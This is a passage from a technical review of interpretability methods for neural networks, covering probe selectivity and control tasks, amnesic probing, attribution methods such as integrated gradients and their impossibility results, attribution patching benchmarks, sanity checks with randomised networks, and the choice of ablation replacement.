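A flexible probe with enough training data might learn to do the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might be a verb in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Probe selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. (It is unrelated to the selectivity of a brain region.)

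| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP probe learned random labels nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had learned parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random labels. On a harder task, finding which other word each word depends on, the large MLP probe did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Shrinking the probe's hidden layer helped, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't do so reliably.

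The choice of measure can also change where a concept seems to be. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because the identity of each word is easier to read there.

Not everyone accepts the test. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that works through prompts and scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the same paper had shown the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that an activation can't contain information about random labels. But the labels depend on which word is present, and activations usually contain that information,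 so a good score on the control task can reflect the activation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure rewards a probe for accuracy but penalizes the effort needed to reach it. Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe learned the task itself, but it means that accuracy alone can't rule this out.

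### The answer was in the input all along

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a more basic objection. A network computes its activations from the input, and processing can't add information about the input. If $T$ is the label, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the activations, then

$I(T; R) \le I(T; S)$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If every sentence produces different activations, which is almost certain in practice, the two sides are equal. An unrestricted probe would therefore do at least as well on the raw sentence as on any layer of the network.

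In the logic problems from the beginning of this report, for example, the premises and the conclusion determine whether the conclusion follows. A probe powerful enough to contain a theorem prover could work out the answer from the prompt alone, without the language model. If such a probe succeeded on layer 18, that would not show that the model had worked out the answer by that layer.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to measure information should use the strongest probe available. A probe gives only a lower bound on the information,

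$I(T; R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average error in the same units. A better probe brings the bound closer to the truth. They see no point in penalising memorisation either, since learning words is a large part of knowing a language.

They then used strong probes to compare multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, in 11 languages. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages. It provided more about the grammatical relations between words, where context matters more, in all 11, but at most 12% more. Because the probes had too little data to extract all the available information, the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative in some languages, even though the true gain can't be negative in theory.

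That failure suggests asking instead how easily a probe can extract the information, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend for future work. In the parity networks, a linear probe on the two raw digits predicts whether their sum is even little better than chance, while a lookup table with 100 entries gets every pair right. The simplest possible probe on the last unit is also perfect. The network has made the information about parity easier to read without adding any.

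Hewitt and Liang's preference for simple probes makes sense as an answer to this question. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call information "explicit" if a neuron could read it directly from the activity of the neurons that feed it, and a weighted sum is a reasonable model of what a neuron can do. The argument is stronger for language models, because a neuron in an MLP block begins by taking a weighted sum of the activation. A linear probe therefore performs an operation that the next layer could also perform, but it doesn't show whether the next layer does so.

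### Information the network doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe could find information that a network did not need for its task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a large collection of sentence pairs and trained one network on only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help with the task. They trained a second network on the same number of ordinary pairs. A probe then had to tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing would score 50%. In one typical design, the probe scored 82.8% on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on the other.

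Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the score for an ordinary network of the same design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But whether the networks' own task required tense still made almost no difference (63.1% when it didn't, 63.8% when it did).

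The researchers also built an artificial task to test whether a network would retain noise. The network received two strings of letters and had to determine whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half the strings, and a probe could detect which strings contained one with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information. The networks in all these experiments were small by today's standards and weren't transformers, but the caution applies more generally because a network may retain information unless training pushes it to discard it.

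Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use directly. They removed a property from BERT's activations and checked whether the model became worse at predicting words. To remove it, they trained a linear probe with weights $w$ and subtracted the part of each activation that lies along them:

$h' = h - \dfrac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe was noticeably more accurate than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the original activations.

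A probe could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information didn't hurt the model, whose accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered the model's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removal hurt the model (about 0.09). Six properties are too few to establish that there is no relationship, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the correlation.

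BERT apparently does make some use of phrase boundaries when it has to work out a word from context. In those tests, it could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's own training, removing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. These effects are small, but removing random directions lowered accuracy by only 0.3 and 0.4. The tests also covered only word prediction and removed the information only from the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have processed it.

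The method of removal strongly affects the result. BERT's activations contain 768 numbers, and the original study removed 585 directions to erase fine-grained parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six experiments and needed 765 projections for the same property. They compared this with mean projection, which removes one direction for each label: the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal, compared with 94.1% before.

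| Property removed | Repeated probes | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With repeated probes, removing random directions did more damage than removing the real ones for two of the three properties, so those results can't show that the model uses the property. Mean projection passed the control every time, as did LEACE, which is mathematically guaranteed to remove all linear information about a concept. BERT does seem to use all three properties, but the damage is much smaller than it first appeared. For fine parts of speech, it is about 29 points with mean projection and 23 with LEACE, compared with 82 in the original study. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to retest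 phrase boundaries. The original result for phrase boundaries was less vulnerable to this problem, because only 36 directions were removed and removing them did no damage.

### Probe weights are a poor map

Researchers have also used probe weights to find the neurons that carry a concept. Dalvi and colleagues did this in 2019, assuming that a neuron with a large weight must matter to the concept. The same assumption is common in brain research. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues used a two-channel example to show why it can fail.

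Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a strong distraction, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Here are three moments with made-up numbers:

| Signal | Heartbeat | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −4 | −3 | −4 | +1 |
| −1 | +3 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| +1 | +2 | +3 | +2 | +1 |

Channel 1 alone has the wrong sign twice, but subtracting channel 2 recovers the signal perfectly. The best decoder therefore has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who read the size of the weights as a map would conclude that the signal is equally strong in both channels, although channel 2 contains none of it. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, the best decoder gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. A map of weights can also miss a location that does carry information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that when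 two brain locations carry nearly the same information, the fitting procedure may use only one of them. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut, and who removes the wrong tissue while leaving in place the tissue that should have come out.

Their remedy is to ask how each channel varies with the decoder's output. For a single linear decoder, this pattern is

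$a \propto \Sigma_x w$

where $\Sigma_x$ contains the covariances between the channels. In the heartbeat example, the output is the signal itself. Channel 1 varies with it, and channel 2 doesn't if the heartbeat is unrelated to the signal, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is the right map. It shows where the signal appears. A surgeon would still need to know whether the patient depends on it there.

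The same arithmetic helps explain the trouble with removing information from BERT. Removing the decoder's direction (1, −1) from the two channels leaves their sum, which equals the signal plus twice the heartbeat, so a new decoder could still recover some of the signal. Removing (1, 0) leaves only channel 2, from which none of the signal can be recovered. With two labels, (1, 0) is also the direction between their average activations, which mean projection removes.

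*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing one probe direction from a network doesn't test whether the network needs the information, even if the probe is sound. Its experiments used small models trained on formal tasks such as parity. The parity probes scored at least 99.97%, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. The parity probes clearly weren't memorising, but an unchanged output after a single removal could still mean that the model was reading the information along another direction.

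In image networks, *Much Easier Said Than Done* found only a weak relationship between the neurons that probes picked out and the neurons whose removal harmed performance. A neuron's selectivity combined with its average activity predicted the harm better.

### The decoder's dictum

Brain researchers are having much the same argument about decoding patterns of brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, named the disputed assumption "the decoder's dictum". Under this dictum, being able to decode information from a pattern is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Ritchie and colleagues think the dictum is false, and their best evidence comes from areas that scientists already understand well.

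Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to the orientation of lines, and decoders can read orientation from scans of the area, but it isn't clear how. The neurons form columns according to their preferred orientation. In humans these columns are about 2 mm across, while each point in a typical scan averages over a cube more than 2 mm wide. The decoder may be using an uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how the area maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the picture. So although the area represents orientation, the decoder may not be reading that representation.

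Most cells in the brain area MT+ encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. Yet decoders read motion more reliably from the primary visual cortex. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly suggest that the primary visual cortex is the one that specialises in motion.

Part of this difficulty disappears in a language model, where the probe has access to the same activation as the next layer, but a successful probe still doesn't show which form of the information the model uses. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Because the two forms map systematically onto each other, a decoder can recover the binary form even if the system uses the decimal one.

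Kriegeskorte and Douglas take a milder view of decoding than Ritchie and colleagues, but they agree about mechanism: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation." The brain goes from a picture to a neural response and then to an action, whereas most decoders go from the response back to the picture. Kriegeskorte and Douglas think a decoder comes closer to a model of processing if it predicts what the person will do. Behaviour can help narrow down which decodable information the brain might use, as it did for object categories in the visual system, a finding Hu and colleagues credit to Grootswagers and colleagues (2018). Ritchie and colleagues maintain that predicting behaviour isn't enough to show that the brain uses the information in a given area. That area might predict a choice only because it receives a copy of the information that another area uses to make the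 choice.

Engineers who use decoders to control a cursor or an artificial limb need accurate output, whether or not the brain uses the information the decoder reads. The same is true of a probe used only to flag deception.

### Probes as tests of a hypothesis

Probes are more informative about mechanism when they test a stated algorithm, as the search for a stored sum did in the parity networks. Ravichander and colleagues observe that when researchers suppress a property, a negative result may be more meaningful than a positive one, because a network that performs just as well without the property doesn't need it. A probe's failure to find a quantity can also be useful, but it is weaker evidence, since the network may hold the quantity in a form that the probe can't read.

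A probe's success is more informative when the researcher can also change the information it reads. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) did this for grammar. In "the author that the critics admire is famous", the verb "is" has to agree with "author", not with the nearer "critics". One hypothesis is that a model gets this right by tracking where the relative clause ("that the critics admire") ends. If so, altering the model's information about the clause should alter its choice between "is" and "are". The study altered this information, whereas amnesic probing deletes it, and found an effect on agreement. This connects a decodable property to a particular decision, as the hypothesis predicted, but doesn't show how the model detects the clause.

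A probe can be highly accurate even though steering along its direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues list this among the field's familiar disappointments. High accuracy therefore can't replace a steering experiment.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on the results of interventions. The study takes activations from the step-by-step reasoning of two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and patches them into runs in which the model has to answer directly. The probe has to predict which patches will lead to the right answer.

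Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average margin of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The probes had therefore found something in the activations, beyond position, that correlates with a successful patch. It could be what makes the patch work or only something that accompanies it, and the probe results don't establish which.

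## Attribution: what a contribution score measures

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Attribution methods instead start from one output and score how much each input, or each component inside the network, contributed to it. For an image classifier, researchers often display the scores as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the highest scores.

Contributions are easy to define in a linear model. If $F = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and the inputs are 2 and 1, they contribute 6 and −2, which add up to the output of 4. A deep network has no fixed coefficients like 3 and −2, but it does have a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Gradient-times-input uses the gradient as the coefficient:

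$\text{score}_i = x_i \dfrac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$

The gradient describes only how the output changes very near the input, so the score can be badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient-times-input gives $x$ a score of 0. But $x$ is the only input, and changing it from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

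Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \displaystyle\int_0^1 \dfrac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5, and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. This is exactly how much the output changed. The same holds with any number of inputs, a property called completeness:

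$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$

### The baseline is part of the question

The score of 1 depends on choosing 0 as the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the score at $x = 2$ is 0.5, with a baseline of 1 it is 0, and with a baseline of −1 it is 2. None of these scores is a mistake, because each divides up a different change in the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral baseline at which the network's prediction is near zero, such as an all-black image. But the formula multiplies each gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so with the black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero. If a network recognises a black cat by its black fur, the fur will still score zero.

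Attribution methods can give different scores even when they use the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the inputs could switch from their baseline values to their actual ones, give each input half. Both sets of scores add up to the output, 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. But they argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples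 to the uniqueness claims, but that several longer lists of requirements do identify the method uniquely.

One of the original requirements, "implementation invariance", is that two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same scores, however differently they work. This is sensible if the aim is to divide credit among inputs, but it means that integrated gradients, applied to the inputs, cannot distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function.

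### Same score, different behaviour

Input scores may still seem a good guide to behaviour. A positive score looks like a sign that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero looks like a sign that the input doesn't matter. Neither follows. With a single input, completeness alone fixes the score at $F(x) - F(x')$, so with a baseline of 0, these three functions all get the same score at $x = 2$:

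| Function | Score | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 1 | None |
| $x/2$ | 1 | Output rises |
| $3x$ up to $x = 1$, then $5 - 2x$ | 1 | Output falls |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

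The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that can bend freely outside that neighbourhood, as the third function in the table does. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

Suppose the user wants to know whether the output falls or rises as an input increases. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly answering "falls", and specificity the chance of correctly answering "rises", each for the least favourable model. For a user who sees only the scores,

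$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$

Someone who ignores the model and answers "falls" 70% of the time achieves 0.7 and 0.3, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

This is a worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, then used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. People do rely on such scores for these purposes. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria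 had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

The questions can still be answered despite the theorem. For a tiny enough change in the input, the gradient gives the right answer. For a larger one, the user can change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output never changes faster than the input. If changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, five random tries have a 92% chance of detecting it, with no false alarms. Testing ten features at once takes roughly 20,000 tries, so direct testing becomes less practical as the question gets broader.

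Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. If two thermometers in the same room supply nearly identical readings, one trained network may rely mostly on the first while another, equally accurate, relies mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is right for one network may therefore be the result of chance in how that network was trained.

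### Scores for components

Researchers often want to know how much a language model's output would change if they patched in a given component's activation from another prompt. They can test this directly, but a model has many components and each test takes a separate run, and a circuit may consist of connections between components, which are far more numerous.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the other prompt, and $m$ a measure of the output, such as the gap between the scores of two possible answers. Then

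$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \dfrac{\partial m}{\partial a}$

This is a first-order estimate, which treats $m$ as a straight line. It is accurate only if the output changes at a steady rate between the two activations. If the saturation function describes how the output depends on a component, patching its activation from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the estimate is $-2 \times 0 = 0$. Patching from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the estimate is 2. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does, reduces such errors.

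Even exact patching can miss a component that has a backup. Suppose the output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ and both $a$ and $b$ equal 1. Setting only one of them to zero doesn't change the output, so patching assigns each an effect of zero. Setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives each component half the credit, which is arguably a better description, though it doesn't show that either one alone is enough.

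Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compared methods of this kind on several language models. Each method ranked the connections in a model by importance. The researchers kept the top-ranked ones, from 0.1% up to all of them, and overwrote the rest with activations from an altered prompt. They then computed

$f = \dfrac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$

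which is 1 if the circuit behaves just like the whole model. The benchmark's main score is the average distance between $f$ and 1 across the circuit sizes, so lower is better. In one task, the model read an unfinished sentence in which two named people go somewhere and one gives the other something, and it had to supply the recipient's name. In another, it answered school science questions. The last column below comes from a small model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. There, 1.0 means that a method ranked every true connection above every false one, and 0.5 is guessing.

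| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

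Attribution patching with integrated gradients along the inputs did best on average, though not on every task. Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen, and worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

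The scores measure how well a set of connections reproduces an output, and they depend on the altered prompts. Replacing a name with a random one tests whether the model ranks the right name above a random name, which is a different task from choosing between the two names in the sentence. The scores also don't measure what each connection does, so a method can locate the connections that matter for arithmetic almost perfectly and still leave open how the model adds. On arithmetic, the best methods found circuits in Llama with a distance of 0.00, the best possible score. In another part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for a step in the algorithm that schoolchildren use, carrying the one. If a model stores the carry somewhere, then overwriting it in 17 + 25 with the value from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. They found only faint signs of such a variable in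 Llama, and results no better than chance in another model. The models may add in some other way, or store the carry in a form that the methods can't isolate.

### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Méloux and colleagues recount that a standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 10,000 places with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, about ten will pass by chance.

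The salmon study is an example of a null test, in which researchers run a complete analysis on something that cannot contain the mechanism they are looking for. Null tests are easy to run on a neural network, because researchers can replace its trained weights with random numbers and leave everything else unchanged.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomized the weights of trained image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network. They looked convincing because people expect a classifier to rely on the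 edges of an object.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after many more layers had been randomised. The outline remained partly because each score contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which is the picture itself when the baseline is black. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A person could easily have mistaken the resulting maps for those of a network trained on the correct labels.

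A method that fails such a test on one task may pass it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps for trained and random networks looked different. Ordinary photographs often contain one prominent object, so a map can highlight the right object without depending on what the network has learned.

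In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature and used the description to judge whether marked words in a passage were the ones that activated it. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones.

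The likely reason is that even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input text. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe and predict, and a network can have one without learning anything. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found learned features, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

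*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and instead restricted the autoencoder, fixing parts of it at random values or holding them close to where they started. These versions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on the interpretability of their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). This is worrying, but the version that matched on interpretability was still partly trained. Its directions could move until their cosine similarity with their starting points fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a learned part with a weight of 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are almost unrelated, that allows a lot of learning. The paper's test on artificial data is easier to interpret. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features that had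 generated the data, although they accounted for 71% of its variance.

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ randomised copies of a network and count the number $k$ that do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value, roughly the probability of such a good result if training had contributed nothing, is

$p = \dfrac{1 + k}{B + 1}$

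With 100 random copies, the p-value can go no lower than about 0.01. When Méloux and colleagues ran this test on BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers. But the film-review results are not evidence that BERT had learned to recognise sentiment.

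A result that passes shows that the finding depends on something the network learned, and not only on the text or the method. Méloux and colleagues call this "a low bar", because a trained network can support several incompatible explanations that all pass. For example, a probe on the last unit of either parity network would easily beat a probe on random copies, so the test could not distinguish the network that adds from the one that compares. In their view, more careful statistics cannot solve this problem. Researchers have to narrow the range of explanations they will accept or, where several pathways could each produce the behaviour, intervene on those pathways separately and together.

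## Ablation and lesions: what breaks when a part is removed

An attribution score often estimates the effect of removing a component. In an ablation, researchers actually remove it. If a model's accuracy drops from 90% to 40% without a certain attention head, then the head matters to the task, at least on those prompts, and a probe can't show that. How much more the result shows depends on what the researchers replaced the head's activation with and how the rest of the network changed in response.

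### Choosing a replacement

Later layers still read the residual stream after a component is ablated, so every ablation replaces the component's output with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses its activation on another prompt, and researchers average the results over many such prompts.

As a made-up example, suppose a neuron's activation is 5 when a model reads a true statement and 3 when it reads a false one. Later layers treat anything above 4 as evidence for "true" and anything below 4 as evidence for "false". Setting the neuron to zero gives those layers unusually strong evidence for "false" on every statement, rather than removing the neuron's influence, because zero is much further below 4 than the neuron ever goes. Setting it to its mean of 4 removes the evidence. Resampling sets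 it to 5 or 3 at random, so the evidence is right half the time.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. They pair each statement with a twin that differs only in being true instead of false, or the reverse. If $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, $\Delta$ is the twin's activation minus the original's, and $v$ is the replacement value, the dose is

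$\lambda = \dfrac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its signal, and −1 gives it the twin's value. In the example, zero ablation is a dose of −4 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. For the false statement it is a dose of +4, which quadruples the signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation does better on average but can still fail for particular pairs. If the neuron's activation is 4.6 for one true statement and 4.4 for its false twin, replacing 4.6 with the overall mean of 4 is a dose of −5.

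*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the zero point is arbitrary. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. This helps researchers isolate a task. If all the prompts are English sentences of the same form, for example, neither method disturbs what the component contributes to reading English. But a component can also look useless because it does the same indispensable thing on every prompt.

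Zero ablation can also do damage unrelated to the component's role. Since all components share the residual stream, zeroing an irrelevant one may give later, relevant ones an input unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to reduce a model to the components that one task needs, and had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation to maintain good performance.

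Mean ablation can also give a neuron an unnatural value. The neuron in the example has a mean of 4 but is never at 4. If a later component responds to the neuron's distance from 4, it receives a 1 on every real statement but a 0 under mean ablation. Resampling avoids this by using only activations that really occur, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it as probably the most principled choice for that reason, though the borrowed activation may still clash with the rest of the prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that harms the model least, so that less of the measured damage comes from the replacement itself.

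### The howling radio

If the replacement does no damage of its own and the behaviour still breaks, the behaviour needs the component. But that doesn't justify naming the component after whatever went wrong. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, the psychologist Richard Gregory recalls making this argument in his first paper. If you take a part out of a radio, the radio may howl, but that doesn't make the part a howl suppressor. It might only have held a voltage steady. Without it, the radio is a different system in which the remaining parts work under new conditions, and the howling is a behaviour of that new system.

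If a chatbot stops refusing harmful requests when researchers remove an attention head, that head might detect harm, or it might just copy the user's words to a position where another component detects the harm.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of brain research on a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the chip in the Atari games console, which is nearly identical to the MOS 6502. Other researchers had photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to run real games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games as the chip's behaviours: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

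Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. In some cases only one game stopped, so a researcher could mistakenly conclude that a transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong*.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. Groups of transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails to start if it needs an operation that no longer works. The other 1,565 transistors, whose removal had no effect, are not necessarily idle. Some may be needed for instructions that these three games don't use, or use only after someone starts playing.

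Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the result is partly due to their choice of behaviours. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. If they had been able to make the processor repeat a single mathematical operation at every step, they could have learned more from removing transistors. They expect neuroscientists to have the same difficulty, because almost nothing an animal does depends on a single aspect of its brain. Removing larger pieces, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might separate broad functions, but they wouldn't call that understanding either.

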